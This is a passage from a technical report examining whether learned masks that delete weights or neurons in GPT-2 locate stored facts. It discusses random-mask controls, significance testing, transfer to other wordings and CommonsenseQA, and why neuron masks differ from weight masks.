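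Another experiment fits this explanation. Bayazit and colleagues started with a finished mask and restored randomly chosen weights to the model, 0.1% at a time. Perplexity on control facts and text first rose, and fell only as the model approached its original state. Restoring weights should have helped from the start if each deletion had just done a little harm. The researchers conclude that the mask had slightly overfitted to the control data. The suppression of the target facts was less fragile, since deleting more weights at random, in steps of 0.5%, did not reverse it.

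### The choice of layers

The mask over all twelve layers damaged the control facts more than masks over fewer layers did, and it suppressed the targets less. It removed 4.4% of the weights it could select, about 3.7 million, and raised target perplexity by 243. A mask over the top three layers removed about 170,000 weights and raised target perplexity by 1,185. The twelve-layer mask could have selected those same 170,000 weights, so its poor result reflects how hard the larger search is for gradient descent and is weak evidence about where GPT-2 stores its facts.

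Masks over the top three, six and nine layers all suppressed the target facts, with average changes of +4.2, +0.4 and −1.4 on the control facts. So the model depends on weights in several places, and the researchers' choice of layers partly determines which ones the search finds. When the mask covered the top six layers, the selected weights were densest in the attention matrices of layers 7 and 12, the lowest and highest of the six.

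### Other wordings of the same facts

To check whether the masks suppressed the facts themselves or only particular sentences, Bayazit and colleagues tested three WordNet sets with 20 wordings that the search had not used. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 492 for communication, 685 for location and 916 for representation. On control facts, it changed by 3, −33 and −7, respectively. They conclude that the result carries over to other wordings.

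The starting values make this less convincing. GPT-2 small had an average perplexity of 3,231 on the target facts in the less favourable wordings, so an average rise of about 700 is an increase of roughly a fifth. In the original wordings, average perplexity on the same three sets more than tripled, from 168 to 547. The comparison is rough because a few wordings with very high perplexity can dominate such averages, but it suggests that the suppression was much weaker outside the sentences used to train the mask. There was also less to suppress in the less favourable wordings, because a perplexity of 3,231 corresponds to a probability of 0.03% for the correct word.

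### How much knowledge there was to remove

A single set is less likely to dominate the average log-probability than the average perplexity. On average across the seven WordNet sets, the log-probability of the correct word fell by 1.1, so its probability fell to about a third ($e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$). The geometric mean of the probability over the sets was about 0.7% before the deletion and 0.2% after it.

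Blind guessing would give each word a probability of 0.002%, so the correct word was still more than a hundred times as likely as chance. The suppression loss targets blind guessing, and on a logarithmic scale the deletion moved the probability about a fifth of the way there, or about two fifths for the magnitude set. It is therefore fair to describe the result as suppression but not as erasure.

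For many of these facts, the model probably had little knowledge to erase. The correct word ranked about 45th on average before the deletion and about 366th afterwards. At either rank, the model's first answer would be wrong. The average could still include facts that the model ranked first and then lost, which would be the most interesting ones. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge from models, addresses this problem by attaching a confidence level to each triplet, based on the model's own predictions, and taking it into account when judging whether the model has forgotten the fact.

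A few facts can also account for most of a rise in perplexity. For four of the seven WordNet sets, perplexity roughly doubled. In a set of 12 facts, this happens if every probability halves, or if one probability falls by a factor of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, for example from 8% to the level of blind guessing, while the others stay the same. Bayazit and colleagues report only averages for each set, so either could have happened in these four sets. In the location and magnitude sets, several facts almost certainly lost probability, because one fact alone could cause the rise only if its probability fell by a factor of about ten trillion for location and a hundred billion for magnitude. The three searches for "change" differ too much to say the same of all of them.

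A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raised a similar objection to the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues. The commenter pointed out that deleting the neurons only lowers the probability of the correct answer, so they cannot contain all of the model's information about the fact. Another commenter replied that finding part of where a fact is stored would still be progress. Defenders of the GPT-2 masks could give the same reply if the selected weights do store part of the fact.

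Later work with learned masks uses measures that are easier to interpret. Elhelo and colleagues discard facts that the model already answers poorly, then measure how much accuracy falls on wordings not used to train the mask. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) uses masks over single weights to undo edits, which are deliberate changes to a fact in a model. It reports the share of facts for which the model ranks the original answer above the edited one, and the share for which its top prediction matches that of the unedited model.

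### Answering questions after further training

Bayazit and colleagues also ran one test of accuracy, using CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions built from ConceptNet. If the deleted weights matter for certain facts, a model without them should do worse on questions that need those facts, even after training on the task.

The researchers kept the 363 of 1,221 test questions that had a single-token answer and an identifiable ConceptNet relation. They trained a mask on the facts behind these questions, deleted the selected weights from GPT-2 small, and then trained the remaining model on the CommonsenseQA training set in three ways. Head tuning freezes the model and trains only a new layer that chooses among the answers. LoRA also freezes the original weights, but adds small trainable matrices (rank 16 here) to each layer. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including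 the ones the researchers had set to zero.

The table shows the intact model's accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points after each kind of deletion, averaged over three seeds. The development set contains another 1,241 questions.

| Training | Model | 363 relevant questions | All test questions | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | Intact | 37.19 | 38.33 | 38.63 |
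| | Weight mask | −14.42 | −6.80 | −1.69 |
| | Neuron mask | −6.61 | −4.22 | −3.74 |
| | Random mask | −3.21 | −1.61 | −0.47 |
| LoRA | Intact | 48.67 | 48.64 | 50.04 |
| | Weight mask | −3.95 | −2.74 | −1.83 |
| | Neuron mask | +1.28 | +1.89 | −0.30 |
| | Random mask | −1.75 | −2.33 | −0.74 |
| Full fine-tuning | Intact | 42.79 | 42.33 | 44.61 |
| | Weight mask | −3.60 | −5.14 | −1.50 |
| | Neuron mask | +1.47 | +2.17 | +0.38 |
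| | Random mask | +2.39 | −0.24 | +0.30 |

The result is clearest with head tuning, where the weight mask lowered accuracy on the relevant questions to 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The random mask removed the same number of weights but lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points.

The other two results are much weaker. A drop of 3.60 points is about 13 questions out of 363, and the sampling error of a single accuracy on that many questions is about 2.6 points. A random deletion appeared to improve the fully fine-tuned model by 2.39 points, which suggests how noisy these measurements are. With full fine-tuning, the weight mask also reduced accuracy more on the whole test set than on the relevant questions. The totals imply a loss of about 5.8 points on the other 858 questions, so the full fine-tuning experiment provides no evidence that the damage was specific to the relevant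 questions.

To test specificity more directly, Bayazit and colleagues split the 363 questions at random into two halves with no facts in common and trained a separate mask for each. The next table gives the change in accuracy on both halves, with the result for a random mask of the same size in brackets.

| Training | Mask trained on | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | First half | −15.11 (−1.75) | −6.95 (−8.00) |
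| | Second half | −7.28 (−2.30) | −9.93 (−6.22) |
| LoRA | First half | −2.95 (−0.93) | −2.02 (−2.75) |
| | Second half | −3.14 (−0.93) | −4.39 (−2.57) |
| Full fine-tuning | First half | −5.33 (−2.94) | +4.39 (+2.19) |
| | Second half | −0.92 (−1.65) | +0.36 (+3.11) |

On average, a mask lowered the score on its own half by 3.6 points more than on the other half. But under head tuning and LoRA, random deletions also did more harm to the second half than to the first, so the raw numbers make the second mask's effect look more specific than it is. After subtracting the random mask's effect under head tuning, the first mask lowers the score by 13.4 points on its own half and not at all on the other, while the second lowers it by 3.7 points on its own half and 5.0 on the other. Only the first mask is therefore good evidence of a specific effect.

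The loss on the relevant questions also shrank from 14.42 points under head tuning to about 4 under LoRA and full fine-tuning. A rank-16 update cannot restore thousands of scattered weights one by one, so LoRA must have made up for the deletion in some other way. The model may have relearned the missing associations, or it may have gained another way to retrieve facts that the deletion left in place. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

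The difference matters if the aim is to remove a fact for good. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) distinguishes removing knowledge from burying it under other information. Its method resembles the suppression loss because it pushes the model's predictions on multiple-choice questions towards a flat distribution. A model with a flat prediction on one question may still be able to work out the answer from other facts it retains, so *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tests whether a model can reconstruct a removed fact in this way. For example, a model that no longer completes "Champagne is a type of" with "wine" might still infer the answer from facts about vineyards. The GPT-2 experiments did not test for this kind of recovery.

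## Random masks of the same size as a control

The null hypothesis is that removing any set of about 600,000 weights from GPT-2 small raises perplexity on a dozen target facts as much as removing the weights the learned mask selects. If that is true, the search has not located those facts. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by deleting the same number of weights at random. They expected random deletion to raise perplexity on the target facts less than the learned mask does. They also expected it to raise perplexity on the control facts and ordinary text more, because the mask was trained to avoid weights that these depend on.

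### How the random masks are built

The researchers matched the number of weights removed separately for each module, such as the MLP in layer 8. If the learned mask removes 3% of the weights in one module and 1% in another, the random mask removes the same shares from those modules, with the weights within each module chosen at random.

A uniform draw over all the maskable weights would place about two thirds of its deletions in the MLP matrices, which contain two thirds of those weights, whereas the learned masks were densest in the attention matrices of layers 7 and 12. If a learned mask did more damage than a uniform draw, the reason might be that deleting weights from those attention matrices is especially harmful. Matching by module rules this out. However, if a fact depended on one attention matrix as a whole, the random mask would damage that matrix too, and the comparison would miss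 the localisation.

Research on pruning, which removes weights to make networks smaller, shows that a random mask can work as well as a chosen one if it keeps the same number of weights in each layer. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested three methods that choose which weights of an untrained network to keep. Accuracy did not fall when they shuffled each mask within its layers before training the network, or when they chose the weights using images with scrambled pixels and random labels. They then used a simple rule to set the share of weights kept in each layer and chose the weights at random. With 95% of its weights removed, an image classifier built this way reached 93.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.39% with a lottery-ticket mask.

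Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, found the same for four methods of pruning untrained networks. These methods generally beat random masks that removed about the same share of weights from every layer, but only because of how much they removed from each layer. Their choice of individual weights added nothing. In contrast, shuffling lowered accuracy for masks that delete the smallest weights of a trained network. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a newer search method whose masks also beat their shuffled versions.

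A module-matched random mask is in effect a learned mask shuffled within each module, so Bayazit and colleagues ran a very similar test on their masks.

### Learned and random masks in GPT-2

On the seven WordNet sets, the random masks raised GPT-2 small's perplexity by 24.3 on the target facts, 14.6 on the control facts and 2.2 on ordinary text. The learned masks changed it by +590.9, −0.2 and +0.5, respectively. In relative terms, the random masks damaged the target and control facts about equally, raising perplexity by 15% and 20%. The learned masks raised it by 364% on the target facts and barely changed it on the control facts.

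In nine of the ten sets, including those from ConceptNet, the weakest of the three learned masks raised target perplexity more than the strongest random mask. The exception is "change", where the figure was 38.7 for one learned mask and 43.3 for one random mask.

The results on control facts are less consistent. Random masks raised control perplexity by 46.2 for the representation set, but changed it by 0.0 for the statement set and 0.2 for the location set. On those last two sets, the learned masks did not preserve the control facts any better than the random masks did.

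This part of the comparison no longer holds in larger models. The table shows the average change in perplexity for the three sets that Bayazit and colleagues tested at every model size.

| Model | Weights removed | Target facts, learned mask | Target facts, random mask | Control facts, learned mask | Control facts, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.2% | +379.0 | +24.2 | +0.7 | +17.0 |
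| GPT-2 medium | 3.6% | +255.6 | +32.1 | +2.5 | +9.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.8% | +5,779.9 | +6.8 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.7% | +536.5 | +1.6 | +3.2 | +0.1 |

In GPT-2 XL the random masks change almost nothing, so the number of deleted weights cannot explain a rise of 536.5. This makes them a useful control for suppression. But because random deletions of this size don't normally harm other facts in this model, and the learned mask harms the control facts more than the random one does, the results do not support the claim that the learned mask preserves other facts better than chance.

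The learned masks for GPT-2 XL may still be specific to the target facts, since they raised perplexity about eightfold on those facts and by only about 10% on the control facts. This evidence comes from comparing two sets of facts under the same mask, and the random masks do not strengthen it.

The smaller deletion only partly explains why random masks become so harmless. The larger models also seem to tolerate random deletions better, since random masks removed a bigger share of the weights in GPT-2 large than in GPT-2 small and still did much less damage.

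### What else has to match

The random mask should also delete the same kind of unit as the learned mask. Removing one input neuron from the first MLP matrix in GPT-2 small removes 3,072 weights that all carry the same signal, while removing 3,072 scattered weights leaves most signals nearly intact. Bayazit and colleagues therefore compare their neuron masks with randomly chosen neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also uses random neurons, matching their number in each layer. Disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, about 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for the random neurons.

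The size of the deleted weights can also matter. Deleting a weight of 0.3 changes a layer's output a hundred times as much as deleting a weight of 0.003 with the same input. Mask training may favour large weights because the gradient for a mask value includes the weight as a factor, although the rescaling in AdamW weakens this effect. The random masks for GPT-2 match the learned masks only in the number of weights in each module, so they could have less effect partly because they delete smaller weights. For each weight selected by the learned mask, a stricter control would delete a random weight of similar size from the same matrix.

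*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses this kind of control in its search for a few neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. It compares these neurons with random ones from the same type of matrix and with those that have the largest weights. It also measures how many random neurons must be removed to do equal damage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero only after nearly 10% of all neurons were removed at random. This measure is useful when removing the same number of random neurons has no effect, as in GPT-2 XL.

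Switching off an inactive unit has no effect, so when units are often inactive, a fair control also has to match how often and how strongly they are active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 26 sparse autoencoder features that seem to help a model correct itself mid-answer. Switching them off lowered the self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with matched activity raised it from 3.8% to 4.2%.

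### A mismatch in the candidate pool

Both masks must also select from the same pool of weights, a rule that is easy to break without noticing. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*. They studied continual learning, where a model trains on several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. To limit forgetting, they let training change only a small part of the model, and compared choosing that part by gradient with choosing it at random.

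The model was Qwen2.5-3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the tasks were code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order. The researchers used LoRA, whose small trainable matrices come in pairs. The product of each pair, scaled by a constant $\alpha$, changes a frozen matrix $W_0$:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

The gradient mask scored every entry of $A$ and $B$ by the average size of its gradient on 64 sample texts, and only the top 10% could change during training. The gradient for $A$, written $\nabla_A \mathcal{L}$, contains $B$ as a factor:

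$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L} = \alpha B^{\top}\, \nabla_W \mathcal{L}$$

Standard LoRA starts with $B = 0$, so the initial gradient is zero for every entry of $A$. The gradient mask therefore selects entries only from $B$, whereas an ordinary random mask selects from both matrices. Comparing these masks changes which entries are available as well as the rule for selecting them.

Sun and colleagues removed the mismatch in two steps. For each of the four earlier tasks, they measured how much the loss rose between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence. They averaged these four increases to measure forgetting. Only values in the same row are comparable, because the level of forgetting drifted between sessions.

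| Comparison | Gradient mask | Random mask | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask selects from $A$ and $B$ | 0.437 | 0.428 | 5 |
| Random mask selects from $B$, but half as many entries as the gradient mask | 0.409 | 0.338 | 7 |
| Both masks select 10% of $B$ | 0.449 | 0.294 | 7 |

With mismatched pools, the two rules looked equally good. Once both masks selected exactly 1,651,508 entries of $B$, the random mask led to less forgetting in all seven seeds, and also in all four seeds on Microsoft's Phi-2.

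The medical task accounts for about 80% of the advantage, and the researchers found no clear difference on the two tasks where they could measure accuracy reliably. The gradient mask learned each task slightly better at first, though it ended with a higher loss on the earlier tasks in six of the seven seeds.

The matched masks still differed in how much of each module they covered. The gradient mask included 29% of the available entries in the attention output matrices but only 4.1% in the second MLP matrices, while the random mask included about 10% everywhere. As a further control, the researchers spread the same number of entries evenly over the modules. Forgetting stayed near the gradient mask's level in three of four seeds, so they could not attribute the gap to the uneven spread.

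These experiments study forgetting in continual learning, and their masks mark weights to train rather than delete, so they are not evidence about where a model stores facts. They show that selecting from different pools of weights can hide a difference between two selection rules. The GPT-2 experiments avoid this problem because their learned and random masks select from the same matrices.

### How many random masks a test needs

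Suppose an experimenter compares one learned mask with $m$ random masks. If the null hypothesis is true, the learned mask behaves like one more random draw, and each of the $m+1$ masks is equally likely to do the most damage. The learned mask therefore comes out on top by luck with probability $1/(m+1)$. If $b$ of the random masks do at least as much damage as the learned one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

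Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend this formula over the common shortcut $b/m$, which gives an impossible p-value of zero when no random draw matches the observed result. With three random masks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4, however large the difference is. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random masks, and 0.01 requires at least 99. If an experimenter tests ten sets of facts and divides the 0.05 threshold by ten to correct for this, each set requires at least 199. Using this many is practical because random masks need no training.

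The three random masks per set in the GPT-2 experiments are thus too few to test a single learned mask, but the ten sets together give much stronger evidence. If learned and random masks were interchangeable, all three learned masks in a given set would beat all three random ones with probability 1/20, since there are 20 ways to choose three masks out of six. If the sets were independent, the chance of this happening in at least nine of ten would be below one in ten billion. The null hypothesis that any deletion of this size does the same damage to the target facts is therefore clearly false for GPT-2 small.

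Papers still commonly use only a few random draws. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses five random interventions for each model and notes that five is too few for a proper significance test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. In some settings the chosen edit did no better than the random ones, and there the paper treats the selection method only as a source of candidates.

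Averages over a few draws can also mislead. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports five trials that each removed six random layers from a small Qwen model. One trial removed the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the four that kept it averaged 350. The mean of all five is about 41,000, far from any individual result.

### What a random mask cannot rule out

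Rejecting this null hypothesis is weak evidence of localisation, because only the learned mask was found by a search. A search can find a very damaging set of weights even if the fact has no particular location.

Suppose that deleting any single weight in a model changes the log-probability of a fact by a small random amount, as often up as down, with standard deviation $s$, and that these effects add linearly. If 600,000 of the 42 million weights are deleted at random, their effects largely cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{600{,}000}\,s \approx 775s$. If a search instead selects the 600,000 most harmful weights, deleting them has an average effect of about $2.5s$ per weight, or 1.5 million $s$ in total, roughly 2,000 times as much. If the same weights have unrelated effects on some other fact, the total effect on that fact is only about $775s$. The learned mask therefore looks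 both powerful and specific, although the fact is spread evenly over the whole model.

Although GPT-2 is not built like this and its weights interact, the example shows that a learned mask should beat a random one by a wide margin whether or not the knowledge is localised.

Checkpoint selection adds to the learned masks' advantage. Bayazit and colleagues searched the saved checkpoints for a mask that met their limits on suppression and side effects, but did not select the random masks this way. A random mask can sometimes meet such limits by chance. One of the three random masks for the location set raised target perplexity by 55.8, and none of the three raised perplexity by more than 4.6 on control facts or 1.9 on text. That mask would have passed the second round of checkpoint selection, which required a rise of at least 40 on the targets and allowed up to 7 on control facts and 2 on text.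 The learned masks for this set raised target perplexity by at least 469, so the size of the effect is much better evidence than whether a checkpoint met the limits.

The researchers also tested whether their masks were spurious by deleting more weights at random. They reasoned that if a mask suppressed the facts only by accident, these deletions should let the model recover them. Starting from the finished masks, they removed additional weights in steps of 0.5% and repeated this with five random seeds. Small additional deletions did not significantly restore the target facts, while perplexity on the control facts and ordinary text rose. They concluded that the masks were not arbitrary.

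This test is too weak to support that conclusion. In the imaginary model above, removing another 210,000 weights at random would typically shift the log-probability by about $460s$, which is negligible next to 1.5 million $s$, so the suppression would persist even though the fact has no location. The test would also miss most cases in which the mask had upset a balance between two weights, for example by deleting one that suppressed a wrong answer. Restoring the correct answer would require removing the particular weight that supports the wrong one, and a random 0.5% deletion has only a 1 in 200 chance of doing so.

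### Masks trained for other facts

A stronger control is a mask trained with the same search but on a different target. If a mask trained on the communication facts suppresses the location facts as well as the mask trained on them does, the search has found weights that matter for such sentences in general. The half-split test on CommonsenseQA was a comparison of this kind.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this control to broad abilities in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each ability, the study replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons that contribute most to it. Replacing the activations of the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks but by only 0.4 points on other tasks. Doing the same to the neurons for other abilities also lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. The study calculated a p-value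 by randomly reassigning tasks to abilities 10,000 times. The p-value was below 0.0001, about the smallest that 10,000 reassignments allow.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) give the clearest example for individual facts in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small blocks called experts in place of its MLP, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers asked the same factual question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more in languages where the model answered correctly. They then switched off these experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked the question again.

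They compared this with two baselines. One switches off the same number of experts, chosen at random from all layers except the top and bottom ones, which the search also excluded. The other switches off the experts identified for a different, randomly chosen question. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
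|---|---|---|
| Identified for the same question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Identified for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Some of these changes are noise, because between 3.2% and 3.9% of the originally wrong answers became right in every condition.

Switching off another question's experts is a stricter control than switching off random ones, because each layer uses only eight of its 128 experts for any given token, and many of the random experts would have been inactive anyway. The other question's experts had passed the same selection steps, yet switching them off did only two to three percentage points more damage than switching off random experts. Most of the effect of switching off a question's own experts is therefore specific to that question.

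Part of this specificity comes from a filter. Before the search, Bandarkar and colleagues excluded about 5% of experts that the router used heavily for many questions. In informal trials, a looser filter increased the damage from both a question's own experts and another question's experts. The low figure for other questions therefore does not show that the model stores its facts separately. The researchers also note that the experts they found may help retrieve a fact without storing it.

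### Masks trained on shuffled facts or untrained networks

Another option is to run the search on a task for which the model has no relevant knowledge. The idea comes from work on probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, probes on one layer of the language model ELMo were about as accurate as probes on random vectors, but much more selective.

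*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control that shuffles the real labels only among internal states from the same position in the text, so a probe cannot score well just by recognising the position. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes on ten different shufflings, with the same capacity and training budget as the real probes.

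*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the vectors came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's ability to memorise, which is a weakness of control tasks.

The obvious equivalent for facts is to swap the answers, so that "A chart is a" is paired with "restaurant". For a mask trained to express facts, if the search finds an equally small mask for the false pairings, it can evidently create associations that the model never learned. This control does not work for the suppression loss of Bayazit and colleagues, because that loss does not depend on the correct answer, so the search would produce the same mask after the swap.

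A better control for suppression would use invented subjects. GPT-2 will predict something after "A blicket is a", although it has no fact to recall. If a search can flatten these predictions with equally few weights and equally little damage to the control facts, success on real facts is weak evidence that the mask locates stored knowledge.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for running the same method on a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it did not correct for the many comparisons. The paper similarly analyses a BERT model with random weights and finds apparent signs that it represents whether film reviews are positive or negative.

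Running the search on an untrained model is a better control for masks that express facts than for masks that suppress them. An untrained language model already gives every word roughly the same probability, so there is almost nothing to suppress. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing with partly trained models, which suit suppression masks better. An early training snapshot may complete "A chart is a" with a plausible noun before it has learned the right one. If a search with the same budget flattens that snapshot's predictions just as easily, its success on the finished model need not depend on the fact.

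## Masking neurons compared with masking individual weights

Bayazit and colleagues ran the same search on the same ten sets of facts with one mask value for each neuron instead of each weight. On average, the neuron masks raised perplexity on the target facts more than the weight masks did, but they also damaged the model's knowledge of the control facts. The table shows the changes for GPT-2 small, averaged over three searches per set, with random masks for comparison.

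| Facts | Mask | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Learned, weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| | Random, weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| | Learned, neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| | Random, neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Learned, weights | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| | Random, weights | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
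| | Learned, neurons | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| | Random, neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

On WordNet, the neuron masks suppressed the targets only slightly more than the weight masks did. They raised perplexity more in five of the seven sets, though the increases for the communication set were close (109.2 and 104.8). The weight masks did slightly better by rank, lowering the correct word by 321 places on average, compared with 289 for the neuron masks. But the neuron searches gave more consistent results. For the "change" set, the perplexity increases from the three weight masks differed by a factor of 36, while those from the neuron masks ranged from 1,198 to 1,492.

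On ConceptNet, the neuron masks nearly erased the target facts, at least in the training sentences. Perplexity rose by 31,617 for fruit, 23,980 for sun and 11,669 for swimming. Blind guessing would give a perplexity of about 50,000. On a logarithmic scale, the neuron masks moved the model roughly 70% to 90% of the way to blind guessing, while the weight masks moved it 10% to 25%.

### Which conclusions depend on the unit

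Whether it masks neurons or individual weights, the search finds a part of GPT-2 small whose removal suppresses the target facts far more than removing a random part of the same size. The learned neuron masks raised target perplexity 30 times as much as random neuron masks did on WordNet, and about 200 times as much on ConceptNet.

Only the weight masks support the claim that the model can lose this part and keep similar facts. On WordNet, the neuron masks raised control perplexity from 73 to 95, a larger increase than random neurons caused. That comparison is imprecise because the average effect of random neurons ranged from −2.1 to +26.2 across the seven sets. On ConceptNet, learned and random neurons did about the same damage to the control facts. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that neuron masks do not reliably find knowledge-critical subnetworks.

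The neuron masks were still somewhat selective. On WordNet, perplexity rose more than fivefold on the target facts and by 30% on the control facts. Masking the learned neurons also harmed performance on ordinary text only about half as much as masking random neurons. The search therefore found neurons that matter less than average for ordinary text, but it did not cleanly separate the target facts from other facts of the same form.

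The apparent location of the facts in GPT-2 small also changes with the kind of mask, even though the model, the facts and the losses are the same. The weight masks were densest in the attention matrices, and much of this density was in head 10 of layer 7 and heads 1 and 9 of layer 12. The neuron masks selected much more of the second MLP matrices.

The neuron mask raised perplexity more than the weight mask did, but it reduced accuracy less on the relevant CommonsenseQA questions. A larger rise in perplexity therefore did not mean that the model had lost more usable knowledge.

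### One neuron, two facts

Bayazit and colleagues suggest that superposition caused the damage to control facts, and that individual weights may separate the facts better because they are smaller units than neurons.

For example, suppose a hidden neuron has an activation of 1 for questions about the capitals of France and Japan, and adds 3 to the scores of both "Paris" and "Tokyo". For each question, the rest of the model gives "London" a score of 4, the correct capital 2, and the other country's capital −1. The table shows the total scores.

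| Deletion | France: Paris, Tokyo, London | Japan: Paris, Tokyo, London |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 2, 4 | 2, 5, 4 |
| The whole neuron | 2, −1, 4 | −1, 2, 4 |
| Only its weight to "Paris" | 2, 2, 4 | −1, 5, 4 |

The intact model answers both questions correctly. Without the neuron, it answers "London" to both. If only the weight to "Paris" is removed, the model gets France wrong but still answers "Tokyo" for Japan. A neuron mask cannot produce this last result because it keeps or removes both outgoing weights together.

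Even here, the weight is specific to a word rather than a fact, so deleting it would also weaken "Paris" as the answer to any other question that activates the neuron. In GPT-2 small, no MLP weight affects only one word. Each of a hidden neuron's outgoing weights leads to one of the vector's 768 coordinates, and the output layer uses these coordinates to compute the scores of all 50,257 tokens.

A matrix can therefore hold facts in a form that neither unit separates. Suppose the input for France is (1, 1) and the input for Japan is (1, −1), and that the outputs for "Paris" and "Tokyo" point in these same two directions. A matrix that stores both associations is the sum of one matrix for each:

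$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the French input into (2, 2) and the Japanese input into (2, −2). If a word's score is the dot product of the output with the word's direction, each correct word scores 4 and the other word scores 0. Deleting the 2 in the top left changes the outputs to (0, 2) and (0, −2), so both correct scores fall to 2. Deleting the whole first neuron has the same effect, because the other weight in its column is already zero. Deleting the remaining 2 as well reduces every score to 0, so both facts are lost.

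Removing only the French fact means subtracting the first matrix in the sum and keeping the second. This requires halving two weights and giving new values to two that were zero, which a mask cannot do. In a much larger matrix, deleting some combination of weights may come close to this result, but finding such a combination does not show that those weights hold the French fact and nothing else.

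### Freedom to fit

The weight masks may instead have done better because they can satisfy the losses in far more ways. In the six maskable layers of GPT-2 small, a weight mask covers 42.5 million weights, while a neuron mask covers 32,256 input neurons. Each layer has 7.08 million weights: 768 × 2,304 in the matrix that computes queries, keys and values, 768 × 768 in the attention output matrix, and 768 × 3,072 in each of the two MLP matrices. The second MLP matrix has 3,072 input neurons and the other three matrices have 768 each, for a total of 5,376 per layer.

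Typical masks select only a small share of the units, which reduces the number of possibilities. The number of bits needed to specify a typical mask that selects a share $p$ of $N$ units is about

$$N\,\big[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big].$$

A weight mask with $p = 0.014$ has a binary entropy of 0.106 bits per weight, or about 4.5 million bits in total. A neuron mask with $p = 0.047$ has 0.274 bits per neuron, or about 9,000 bits in total. By this measure, the weight mask has about 500 times as much freedom.

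Specifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits, so specifying the answers to 40 target facts takes about 620. Even a neuron mask has many more bits than that, which may be why both kinds of mask suppress the targets easily. The WordNet search also has to preserve the model's predictions on 9,751 control facts, and here the choice between neurons and weights could matter more, because a neuron mask has less than one bit per control fact and a weight mask has about 460.

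These figures are upper limits, since many masks have nearly the same effect and gradient descent can reach only some of them. But weight masks are also more powerful than neuron masks in principle. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed this by proving a conjecture of Ramanujan and colleagues about masks over random networks. For any ReLU network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide almost certainly has a weight mask that makes it reproduce the original network to any desired accuracy.

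The construction by Malach and colleagues imitates one weight of the target network at a time. An input can reach the output through many random hidden neurons, and the strength of each route is the product of two random weights. With enough routes, some product will be close to the desired weight, and the mask keeps that route and deletes the others. A neuron mask cannot do this, because it has to keep or remove all the inputs of a hidden neuron together. Malach and colleagues also showed that for networks with one hidden layer, choosing neurons is no more powerful than training only the output weights on top of random hidden neurons. Networks in which only the output weights are trained cannot efficiently imitate even a single ReLU neuron.

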